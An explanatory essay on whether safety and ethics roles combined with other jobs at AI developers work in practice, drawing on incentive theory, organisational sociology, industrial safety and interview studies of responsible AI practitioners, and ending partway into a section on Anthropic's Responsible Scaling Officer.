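# Whether dual-hatted safety and oversight roles at AI developers work in practice

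## What a dual-hatted safety role is and what it would mean for one to work

A dual-hatted safety role is a safety, ethics or oversight duty whose holder also has another substantial job. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use the arrangement at several levels. A chief scientist may also be the officer for the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests its models for and how it responds when it finds them. An engineer may review other teams' products for ethical problems in the time left after writing code. A full-time professor may chair the safety committee of a company's board. Other industries have used the arrangement for longer. Some data protection officers, compliance officers in finance and engineers who certify aircraft on a regulator's behalf also do other work.

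The alternative to a dual-hatted role is a dedicated post. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) examined 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such posts. They sorted the work into seven occupations, including engineer, data scientist, policy analyst and director. Citing earlier research, they also note that often only large technology companies can afford such staff, while smaller firms rely on public guidance or hire consultants. Cost is therefore one reason to combine safety work with another role. It is a poor explanation at the largest developers, which could pay for a separate officer but have sometimes preferred a senior person who already had a job.

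Much of the disagreement about these roles comes from the difference between designation and performance. Designation means only that a policy, title or organisation chart names someone for a duty. That person may lack the time, information or authority to perform it, and outsiders can usually see little beyond the designation. Direct evidence on outcomes is thin, so much of the reasoning below comes from economics, the sociology of organisations and industrial safety, where companies have argued for decades about who should hold such duties and whom they should answer to.

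### Four forms of the role

An executive who holds safety as a second title has rank and can usually reach the chief executive the same day. But such a person seldom has much spare time, and the safety duty may well require slowing down the work of their first job. In a merged function, one manager runs safety and another area, such as research, as a single department, as OpenAI has arranged it. Safety is then part of the manager's main job and should not suffer from simple neglect, but that manager also settles disagreements between the two halves of the department, and the people above may never learn of them.

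Part-time and volunteer staff include champions, who work in a product team and promote ethics, privacy or security alongside their main job. They are close to the work but have little rank. How much time they get for the role depends on a line manager with deadlines to meet, and in interviews they regularly complain of having too little. A part-time director sits on the board or one of its committees and has a main occupation elsewhere. Directors face much less pressure from product deadlines than engineers do, but because they come in only a few times a quarter, they depend heavily on what management chooses to show them.

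### Six tests of whether the role has substance

In the ordinary sense, a safety role works if some decisions come out differently because someone holds it, and if less harm follows. Both are hard to observe from outside, and the second is hard to observe from anywhere. Six conditions are easier to check:

- Stop authority: the power to delay or block a training run (the long computation that produces a model), a release or another decision without first persuading its owner.
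- Protected time: working hours reserved for the safety duty that other deadlines may not take.
- Reporting line: the chain of managers who set the holder's priorities, pay and promotion, and whether those managers also own the decisions under review.
- Access to information: whether plans, test results and incident reports reach the holder early enough to matter, and without a fight.
- Protection from retaliation: whether the holder's job and prospects survive an unwelcome finding.
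- A record of use: dated cases in which the holder exercised these powers, with the decision that changed.

Accident investigators have asked for similar things. After the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, the Baker Panel surveyed process safety culture at five US refineries. Process safety means controlling dangerous substances and plant, as distinct from preventing slips and falls. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Kerin interviews the safety consultant Andrew Hopkins about the 1974 disaster at the Flixborough chemical works in Britain. Hopkins lists the panel's signs of a healthy safety culture: people with process safety responsibilities have the authority and resources to make changes, problems are corrected promptly when workers raise concerns, and pressure from operations does not lead to cut corners.

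The list includes the record of use because a power on paper may have little effect on what people do. Companies with hazardous sites have tried to help workers stop unsafe work through assertiveness training and policies that give them the authority to stop. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, report that an earlier focus-group study found that these measures do not necessarily address the most common factors in such decisions, and that a decision to stop can take different forms. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a narrower release or another two weeks of testing, so a good record has to include more than outright vetoes. An empty record could mean either that nothing needed stopping or that nobody dared to intervene.

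The number of reviews a safety role completes does not settle whether the role works. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish two things that companies tend to report as one. "Safety work" is activity whose primary purpose is managing safety, while the "safety of work" is the prevention of injury itself. They argue that because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, organisations use evidence of safety work in its place. At an AI developer, that could mean reporting reviews held and committee meetings minuted instead of releases changed and harms avoided. Rae and Provan also describe safety work as primarily a performance, which an organisation may need in order to convince stakeholders that it is doing enough, even where the work prevents nothing. Their model is theoretical and cannot show that any particular company's reviews are empty,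 but it does give a reason to discount a bare count of them.

This confusion also affects people whose profession is safety, not just those with two jobs. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that the safety professionals in the study often could not state an objective for their own tasks.

### Competition for time

Suppose an engineer must review 40 product changes a quarter for safety, and a proper review takes 6 hours, for a total of 240 hours. The engineer's manager allows 20% of the quarter's 520 working hours (13 weeks of 40 hours) for reviews. That is 104 hours, or 43% of the time needed. The engineer can do 17 reviews properly and leave 23 undone, or spend an average of 2.6 hours on each of the 40.

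If the engineer spreads the hours evenly, the log at the end of the quarter shows 40 reviews out of 40. If a product launch then takes half of the reserved time, the average review drops to 1.3 hours, but the log still shows 40 out of 40. Nobody in this example has opposed safety or overruled anyone. Doing the whole job properly would take 46% of the engineer's quarter, close to a half-time post. A sensible engineer would spend the available hours on the riskiest changes, but that helps only if a quick look is enough to identify them.

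*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a general explanation for why hours would drift from the reviews to the launch. It considers an employer who wants two things from one worker, one that the employer can measure, such as units produced, and another that the employer can't, such as care. Its running example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore drills the basic skills that the tests cover at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

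The argument requires the strong assumption that effort on the two tasks is perfectly substitutable. The worker's private cost depends only on the total, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), and each additional hour costs more than the one before. Let the reward per unit of effort be *α*₁ on the first task and *α*₂ on the second. A worker who puts effort into a task keeps adding to it until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more, so that *α* = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Because *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂) is the same for both tasks, the worker will divide effort between them only if *α*₁ = *α*₂. But the employer cannot measure effort on the second task and so cannot reward it, which makes *α*₂ zero. If *α*₁ is positive, the worker will therefore put all their effort into the first task.

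Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, and that on a fixed wage they will work to that point and divide their effort as the employer wishes. Rewarding the measured task, rather than laziness, draws effort away from the unmeasured one. They prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract among those that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured results is a flat wage, even though the employer could pay for the measured task and even if the worker does not mind risk. The same logic applies to rewards other than money. A research lead who wins promotion for shipping models, and hears nothing either way about the quality of safety reviews, has the same incentive to put effort into shipping at the expense of the reviews.

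The employer then has several remedies. It can find a way to measure and reward the neglected task, though this is often impossible. It can weaken the reward for the rival task. It can also forbid the rival activity for some or all of the time, as protected time does. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that such constraints substitute for rewards wherever performance is hard to assess. In their analysis of personal business on company time, the activity most worth forbidding is the one that most readily attracts too much attention, even if it is not the least valuable. By analogy, a company might do well to relieve its safety officer of a research job because the research is absorbing.

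The employer can also split the tasks between people. With two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best arrangement gives the hardest-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easiest-to-measure to the other, and offers strong rewards only to the second. They also find that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Under this model, then, the safety duty should go to one named person who does not also hold a job with a quarterly target.

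Holmstrom and Milgrom's result on job design may not fully apply to AI developers. The evidence they cite comes from sales forces and fast-food franchises, which are very different from research laboratories. They write that their model "caricatures" the problem of constructing jobs, since real tasks such as output and quality cannot always go to different people. They also assume that doing one task does not make the other easier, while defenders of dual-hatted roles believe that it does.

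### Role conflict and decoupling

The other common failure is role conflict, in which the holder's other job rewards an outcome that the safety duty may require them to oppose. More hours would not fix this. Suppose the engineer in the example has all 240 hours and, in review number 31, finds a fault in a product whose launch decides the engineer's bonus. The engineer had enough time to find the fault, but could lose the bonus by reporting it.

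InsuranceNewsNet's *Organizational Reporting Structure* describes the textbook conflict, in which a safety professional receives contrary orders from an immediate manager and the manager of the production line. An executive with two titles is in a more awkward position, because the contrary demands come from jobs the same person holds, and colleagues may never learn of the conflict. The conflict can also affect judgement before any decision arises. Hopkins told Kerin that staff are almost always under pressure to go faster and cut costs, often with financial incentives attached, and that this inevitably biases risk assessments in favour of the quickest or cheapest course. This is an experienced accident analyst's judgement, not a measured effect, but if he is right, someone in a conflicted role may sincerely see fewer reasons to object.

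If both failures persist while the title stays in place, the result is what sociologists call decoupling, in which a formal structure exists on paper but daily work goes on as if it did not. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure from its day-to-day activities. The formal structure is the chart of offices, positions and programmes, together with the stated goals that link them. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt such structures because the law, public opinion or professional custom treats them as the mark of a responsible organisation, whereas the usual theory held that organisations build them to coordinate work. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves.

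An organisation runs into trouble when it inspects whether its work follows its formal rules. General rules rarely fit particular cases and take time to follow, and close checking would put the mismatch on public record. So the organisation decouples its rules from its work, loosening the connection between them. It leaves the work to professionals out of managers' sight, keeps goals vague, and makes inspection ceremonial. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. The arrangement depends on a shared assumption that colleagues are acting in good faith and doing their jobs properly, so it would be rude to check. Participants need not be cynical. They often sincerely try to make things work behind the scenes, which is one reason decoupling can last.

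Meyer and Rowan expected this pattern where output is hard to evaluate, and their examples included research and development units, schools and government bureaucracies. The safety of an AI model fits that description fairly well. But their theory is about why organisations in general drift this way. For a particular company it is a hypothesis, which can be checked with the six tests, above all the record of use.

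A later refinement makes the check harder to pass. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that demands for accountability and transparency now press organisations to do what their policies prescribe, and that a gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the old gap between policy and practice. In a means-ends gap, people carry out the policy in full but nobody knows whether it serves its purpose. They expect this to bring ever more complex internal structures, perpetual reform and the diversion of resources from core goals. An AI developer could give its safety officer all the time and powers on the list, record each review faithfully, and still run tests that fail to detect the dangers they are meant to detect, a failure that would have little to do with how many jobs the officer holds.

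### Whether to separate the roles or combine them

The most forceful argument for separation comes from accidents in which someone in the organisation knew of the danger beforehand. Hopkins says that some technical staff will understand that a proposed course is too risky, but that they generally answer to relatively low-level business managers and their concerns do not reach the top. His remedy is a separate function under a chief engineer or chief process safety risk officer who answers directly to the chief executive. Its specialists still play an active part inside the business units, but senior people in their own line, rather than the heads of those units, evaluate their performance. The specialists are also not eligible for bonuses based on production, profit or cost reduction.

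Hopkins adds that bp adopted this design after the Deepwater Horizon accident and that process safety improved significantly. He advocates the design and gave no figures in the interview (The Chemical Engineer, 2024), so his claim is informed testimony. A case study by Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo also supports the design. It describes three situations at an oil and gas company in which, they argue, dispersing decisions to local units contributed to bad outcomes. The study covers only one company, and Hopkins also co-wrote it. Their companion paper, *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, proposes a balance in which safety experts are located in the operating units but report through an independent line of high-level specialists.

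Independence does not guarantee influence. In the ethnography by Provan, Rae and Dekker, line management's objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), an interview study of safety professionals at an energy company, found contradictions in the role itself, including a tension between influence through relationships and formal authority. *Safety professionals “not influential”*, a trade-press report in AMSJ on another set of interviews, quotes the researcher, Pryor, as saying that managers trust safety staff with strategic advice when those staff have credibility and share the managers' understanding of the business. She adds that this does not happen often and that most safety staff are confined to the technical side of carrying out a strategy others have set.

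One argument for combining the roles is that a head of research already has the credibility that Pryor's safety managers lack. They attend the meetings where a project takes shape, and they hear of a worrying result from the colleague who found it, perhaps weeks before a formal report would reach a separate office. Their objections are also harder to dismiss as ignorance of the work, because they have shipped models themselves. In a related argument about workplace health and safety, Ughetto (2018) holds that middle managers play a crucial part and arguably should be the cornerstone of company policy, but don't necessarily get the same recognition as the specialists, with whom they are in tension or even competition.

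A separate safety post may also make other staff feel less responsible for safety. In *'Professional' Challenges for the Safety 'Industry'*, a consultant's paper on a practitioners' blog, Long reports that some large organisations were merging safety into project management because having a safety department had led other staff to treat risk as that department's job. The evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is plausible.

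Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for this view because it doesn't assume that the two tasks are perfect substitutes. For a worker who does some of both tasks anyway, the best reward for the measured task rises or falls with *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂). *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly to the worker, and *C*₁₂ measures how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. If the tasks get in each other's way, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the employer should weaken the reward for measured work. The employer should strengthen it if *C*₁₂ is negative, meaning that doing one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured work then also increases the unmeasured work.

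The research job has to make safety work easier for the person who does it, which is a narrower condition than defenders of dual-hatted roles usually set. In the model, the company's benefit from having one person know both research and safety has no similar effect. Research work clearly will make safety work easier in some cases. If an engineer who knows the product could finish a proper review in 3 hours instead of 6, the 104 hours in the invented example would cover 34 of the 40 reviews, though the bonus would stay the same. But Hopkins, writing about the temporary fixes that companies make to keep plants running, remarks that operations staff may not understand what can go wrong, however well they know the job.

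The two camps are partly answering different questions. Someone inside the work is better placed to understand it and spot problems early, while someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on a release is better placed to hold it up. Hopkins's design tries to get both advantages by putting specialists in the units but having their pay and promotion decided elsewhere, and it may be the better default where a company can afford the staff. It cannot supply the personal standing of a chief scientist, which may matter a good deal in a young company where authority follows technical reputation. The right arrangement for a given developer depends on why its warnings fail. If the safety staff learn of plans too late, or lack the knowledge to judge them, a line job is a real advantage. If people already know of the danger and cannot get anyone to act, giving the safety duty to the manager responsible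 for the deadline is likely to make matters worse.

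## Volunteers, part-time ethics staff and responsible AI champions in technology companies

Technology companies usually call their AI ethics work "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work. The studies are peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, based on interviews, surveys, observations or workshops with industry practitioners. The review excludes papers that only tested a tool or an algorithm, and studies confined to universities or the public sector. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases by keyword, and then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers.

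More than 120 of the 161 papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The problem appears in the earliest studies, from 2019, and still appears in those from 2025. The figure doesn't measure the share of companies or projects in which ethics work was given lower priority, and interviewees are more likely to mention obstacles when asked about them. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that meet the review's own criteria, so they are close to the work they reviewed. Still, the problem is probably substantial, because many research teams have heard about it over six years.

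The same papers record a change in who does the work. In the earlier studies, individual advocates typically started it and improvised. Developers came across bias "by happenstance", or began an informal check after a chat at the water cooler. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated posts for engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and regular procedures for testing fairness. Deng and colleagues also cite a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Unpaid enthusiasts like those of 2019 therefore don't represent the whole field today, though practitioners in the most recent studies still report far fewer staff for responsible AI than for building the models.

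Most of this evidence comes from interviews. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while three reported structured observation of people at work and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn what people in these jobs find hard, but not whether a different arrangement would have changed a product. That would require comparing similar teams that have a full-time reviewer, a part-time reviewer or none, which the interview studies discussed below do not do.

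Most of the research also concerns older predictive systems, such as those that score or rank people. Deng and colleagues call generative AI substantially under-studied and recommend that future research look at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may produce different dynamics. Applying the findings to those companies is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable for the findings on deadline pressure, since deadlines are hardly looser there. The findings on status seem less certain to carry over, because a safety researcher at a company founded around safety may have standing that an ethics reviewer at an advertising business lacks.

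### Hours taken from another job

The clearest figures on volunteers date from late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Eleven of the 26 worked on responsible AI outside their official job. The other 15 had official roles, and seven of those had moved from another post in the same organisation, most often project management. Fourteen of the 26 worked on their projects alone.

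In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were being prepared for use, and their results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team. One advantage of volunteering, then, was that people could show a problem existed before anyone had budgeted for it. But it also meant that those companies paid for the work only after someone had done it for free. Rakova and colleagues add that these volunteers went far beyond their job descriptions and sometimes risked their careers.

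Full-time ethics work can also become volunteer work. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 professionals at eight US technology companies, five of which had at least 80,000 employees. Twenty-one of the interviewees were full-time employees, and five were contractors or volunteers. One interviewee said their company had laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer. This is a single case, but it shows how little outsiders learn from being told that a company still does AI ethics work, since that can be true even after the company has cut the hours spent on it.

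The fall from eleven volunteers in one sample to five volunteers and contractors in the other does not measure progress. Ahlawat and colleagues searched LinkedIn for people whose profiles carried headings such as "responsible AI", which favours people who already have the title. They deliberately included volunteers and contractors because ethics teams were small and new and sometimes relied on them for essential work that the company had not funded. Neither sample can show how common the arrangement is across the industry, and neither study measured volunteers' hours.

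Full-time staff can also be short of time. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI staff often work within schedules and budgets set by model developers or product teams, which leaves them unrealistically little time to check fairness or privacy. In two of the studies they cite, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said this had led them to make surface-level evaluations when they could have done deeper ones. The problem is worse at start-ups, because a company struggling to survive has few people to spare for such work.

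Full-time ethics employees also spend much of their week on work other than ethics. No rule obliged product teams to share their plans, so the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had to find out for themselves what those teams were building. Some teams kept their release dates secret. One applied researcher, among the first hires on a new team, spent much of their time building contacts and relied on what they called "folk knowledge" to learn which systems needed an audit. When the ethics team had too few managers to build these contacts, engineers and scientists did it outside their formal duties.

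When a team does ask for advice, it often asks late. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, of whom 21 were mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Interviewees said that product teams tended to consult them after training a model and shortly before deploying it. By then, any serious problem had to be fixed in a rush before the launch, if it could be fixed at all. They had better experiences when a team consulted them while the product was still an idea, because their suggestions could then change the design without putting the launch date at risk. Protected hours would therefore help less if they fell in the last two weeks of a project.

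### What appraisal rewards

Volunteers have more trouble than full-time staff getting credit for responsible AI work in performance reviews. An interviewee told Rakova and colleagues that many of the volunteers on the team had trouble presenting this work in their evaluations. Someone whose job title includes responsible AI can expect the annual review to cover it, but a data scientist who spent four hours a week on it may have a manager with no way to credit that time, and will have slightly less data science to show. This is a clear example of the multitask problem described in the previous section.

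An official title solves only some of this. Most of Rakova's interviewees, both official and volunteer, said they had no measures that could show what their work achieved, and work was usually judged by the revenue it generated. Some tried to measure theirs in clicks or new users, which fitted badly. Others argued that it costs less to deal with a risk before launch than after. That is a sensible argument to make to a manager, but it is hard to prove when the harm never happens.

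Ali and colleagues found much the same a few years later. Their interviewees described "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, which a company uses to steer all its teams. Employees were promoted for contributing to those metrics. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Dave, was advised early on that getting the chief executive to name a single North Star metric for ethics or fairness would change everything. Another, a doctoral student on an internship, had to show that slowing down a platform's engagement would cost the company less than the harm that engagement caused. The company required evidence concrete enough to predict losses, and it favoured engagement until someone produced it. He saw no evidence that met this standard during his time there.

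Practitioners spend a lot of effort on better measurement as a remedy, but engineers who were offered a fairness toolkit would ask whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and no law or agreed standard supplied one. Ali and colleagues also argued that trying to measure a goal that may not be measurable takes time away from practices likely to help. Any company that plans to pay its part-time ethics staff by results would quickly run into these problems.

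Some companies have begun to change the incentives. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which good documentation of a model's evaluation had become one of the key performance indicators for some employees, which kept them at a laborious task that earlier practitioners had done unrewarded. But such a target rewards documents, and an employee can produce excellent documents about a model that ships unchanged. Ahlawat's interviewees tried something more ambitious, which was to have the ethics team and the product team share targets. Shared targets may matter more to a volunteer than any personal bonus, because they give the volunteer's manager a reason to want the work done.

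Ahlawat and colleagues also suggest a measure closer to outcomes. A company that has built a bias test into the system its engineers use to try out product changes could count how often changes that fail the test go ahead anyway. This count would take little effort to keep and would record how the test is actually used. It would be informative whether the person behind the test worked on it full-time or part-time.

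### Authority over releases

Full-time and part-time ethics staff look most alike in their lack of authority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team told Rakova and colleagues that more senior people made the decisions and that it was hard to relay ethical concerns between the team and the managers. Four years later, full-time employees told Ahlawat and colleagues much the same. An applied scientist recalled the instructions for a high-priority launch three months away: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

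Most of Ahlawat's interviewees had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, since a fix, unlike a measurement, may delay or remove a feature. Several accepted this division and saw their job as giving product managers accurate information. Some thought the managers should then decide, because an ethics specialist might not know enough about the costs and benefits. This argument is reasonable, and it would apply more strongly to a part-time reviewer. But someone who sees the job this way has in effect declined the authority to stop a product, and a company that wants a check on its product managers shouldn't count that person as one.

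Formal release procedures gave some ethics teams leverage over products. Ahlawat and colleagues describe how these procedures were optional at first, and ethics staff had to ask product teams to take part. With support from senior leaders, they later became compulsory, with several checkpoints and named people who had to approve each stage. At some companies, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before a release and leave others for a later version. In a dispute over a generative AI product, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because of the risk of misuse. The ethics team had no veto, and the product team refused to limit a feature it wanted to sell, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

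Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, with a committee to approve sensitive cases. Elsewhere, much depended on whether a particular manager was willing to listen. One director, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had criticised racial bias in the algorithms of his part of the business several times. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team can have little influence on the releases of product managers who have not heard of it.

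Ethics staff who lack authority often rely on other sources of it, the best of which is law. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that one lawyer saying a change is legally required can override any amount of displeasure among executives. A public scandal also gives ethics staff authority for a while, and during elections or periods of unrest some ethics teams could impose fixes that product teams would normally resist. At other times, staff present ethical problems as quality problems. One of Ali's interviewees very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

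Each of these methods narrows the work. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's practice of releasing the most basic workable version of a product. An issue gets attention if a regulator may ask about it, if it affects very many users or if newspapers have covered it. Some teams had shifted so far towards legal compliance that they had little capacity left for explaining decisions to users or giving them more control. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to start such work when there was no legal risk in the near or medium term and the work would significantly hurt the product. This is discouraging for a company worried about rare and severe harms, because a harm that has not yet happened will not have prompted a regulator's letter or a newspaper story.

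Rank is another source of authority. Several of Rakova's interviewees said their seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. This gives some support to assigning safety duties to senior people who already have another job. But relying on rank also makes the check fragile, because when the senior person leaves or loses interest, colleagues stop listening to the junior people who do the reviews.

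A veto would be stronger, and people who do this work asked for one at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference. There, 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary company that resembled those in the interviews. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to stop an AI system, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members. The power would count only if nobody could overrule it on other grounds. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they were proposing a veto rather than reporting on companies that had tried one. Deng and colleagues report that internal review boards for algorithms, a milder version of the idea, remain relatively rare and often lack clear authority or resources where they exist.

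### Who carries the risk

Ali and colleagues' central finding is that people who raise concerns take a personal risk when no procedure requires anyone to raise them. An interviewee called Sam said that being loud about slowing a product down was risky because the process didn't provide for it and she had to appeal to the leadership. Another interviewee, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left when he realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He thought it unreasonable to expect people who were often too junior for such decisions to tell a team to cancel its product.

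Interviewees also said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of the risk. They were often the most committed to the work, having experienced discrimination themselves, and felt obliged to speak up when others stayed silent. One woman described having to stay diplomatic and gracious when she received hostile comments. As an example of what could happen, interviewees usually cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. A company that leaves ethics to whoever cares most will tend to put the burden on these people, and the arrangement will appear fair because they volunteered.

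The many refusals make the findings on risk harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain their 25 interviews. Many declined, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of those who took part would not allow a recording. The findings may overstate the risk, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk and people who found the job easy had little to gain from an hour with a researcher. But they could also understate it, because those with the most to fear from their employer may have stayed silent.

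Stress and burnout appear throughout this literature, but nobody has measured well how common they are. A few of Rakova's interviewees described stress from the work, and the researchers noticed that some interviewees' voices changed when discussing accountability or ethical tensions. Some had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews. That may mean little, since people in the industry change jobs often and there is no comparison with colleagues who did other work. Deng and colleagues report that, across many studies, practitioners attribute burnout to understaffing, which pushes them beyond their formal roles to keep the work going. Seeing this, some of their colleagues choose projects with better resources.

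Volunteers plausibly have a heavier workload than full-time ethics staff, since they do two jobs and get credit for one, but it is less clear that their jobs are less secure. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs, either before the study began or after they had taken part, and one said that executives could wipe out an ethics team's work overnight. Someone who reviews models on top of an engineering job still has the engineering job if the ethics budget is cut. This may make part-time reviewers a little bolder than full-time ones, at least until an objection affects the manager who decides their next promotion. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Ahlawat and colleagues compared the two groups, so the question remains open.

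Frequent reorganisation makes these problems worse for people who depend on goodwill. The intern in Ali's study had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. A volunteer who has spent a year getting to know the right product manager may have to start again after a reorganisation, while an employee with formal powers keeps them.

### Champions inside product teams

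Some companies try to formalize such volunteering through a champion network. They name a champion in each product team and link the champions to a central office that can train and advise them. Ali's interviewees often thought AI ethics should copy the formal checks used in privacy and security. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that both fields still rely on individual workers in software teams who champion the cause. Ahlawat and colleagues, drawing on the same research, note that privacy and security champions were early adopters who tried out new practices with their teams. They add that practitioners in these fields lacked institutional power, so they tended to achieve small or one-off changes and struggled to alter how product teams made decisions.

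The strongest argument for champions, as for research heads who also run safety, is their access to information. A champion hears of a plan when the team makes it and can give the early advice that Ali's interviewees found most effective. Product teams also sometimes rejected ethics staff as outsiders who did not understand their platform, an objection that would be harder to make to an engineer on their own team.

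How a company selects its champions affects which products they cover. If it waits for volunteers, the network will reach the teams where somebody already cares. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the product teams that agreed to work with ethics staff often had a member with a personal interest in ethics or fairness and some time to spare. Ali's interviewees likewise worked closely with willing teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. The director who saw no need for a fairness review would probably not have put a champion forward. Appointing a champion in every high-risk team would cover the teams that volunteers miss, but some of the people appointed would not want the job.

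Enthusiastic volunteers also need training. In a separate count, Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers reporting that even people charged with responsible AI often lack the expertise to do it well. In one of these studies, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from its data. This is often a mistake, because a model can infer a person's sex from other details and the deletion makes the bias harder to measure. In another, practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. Specialists make such errors too, but a champion with two hours a week has less chance to learn to avoid them. A network can help by giving its members mentors and peers to ask, and Deng and colleagues cite research in which practitioners acquired skills this way.

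The number of champions a company announces is a poor measure of how much time they spend on the role. Suppose a company announces 300 responsible AI champions, each with two hours a week for the role. Together they supply 600 hours a week, the equivalent of 15 people working 40 hours each. If half the champions lose those hours to product launches, the equivalent falls to seven and a half people, but the company can still announce 300 champions. A reader of such an announcement would want to know how many people do the work full-time, how many hours the others have, and whether their managers are allowed to take those hours back.

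A company can also reduce the hours the role requires. Some of the teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied built fairness and toxicity tests into the platform where engineers already tried out changes, so the results appeared automatically. Others set up shared filters for harmful content that any product could use. A champion with two hours can then use them to examine results that look wrong instead of running the tests. This method suits known problems in familiar products, but a new kind of model brings harms that nobody has yet written a test for, and finding those takes open-ended attention, which a part-time role is least likely to have.

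Ahlawat and colleagues report that an ethics team could often build a technical test by agreement with one willing product team, but release procedures typically became standard only when leaders imposed them. This is a problem for champions, because they usually report to the manager of the product they are meant to question. A champion who finds a serious fault needs a way to raise it with someone above that manager. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies define such routes, assign responsibility clearly and provide dedicated staff.

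A few of Ali's interviewees described compulsory assessments that suggest one way to divide the work. The product team filled in an assessment at the start of development, and if the answers showed a sensitive use, the team needed a committee's approval. A trained champion could handle the assessment well in a few hours a week, and might do it better than someone from head office. Refusing approval also takes little time, but the people who do it need enough authority that the product manager cannot ignore them.

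## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes two of its original promises. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk, and it would appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, but it has kept the RSO role.

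The RSO has the rank that most of the volunteers and champions in the previous section lacked. Both people known to have held the role are co-founders with senior technical jobs, so a product manager would find it hard to ignore them. But someone who helps build the models may still not judge them strictly, or have enough time to do so.

### Who holds the office

Sam McCandlish was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024, when Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Kaplan had introduced himself as Anthropic's chief science officer ten months earlier, in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) to the US Senate. *Jared Kaplan*, an undated NeuronFeed profile, also lists him as an associate professor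 of physics at Johns Hopkins University but does not indicate how much of his time that takes.

Anthropic has twice given the office to someone who helped establish scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. This finding is the scientific basis for building larger models.

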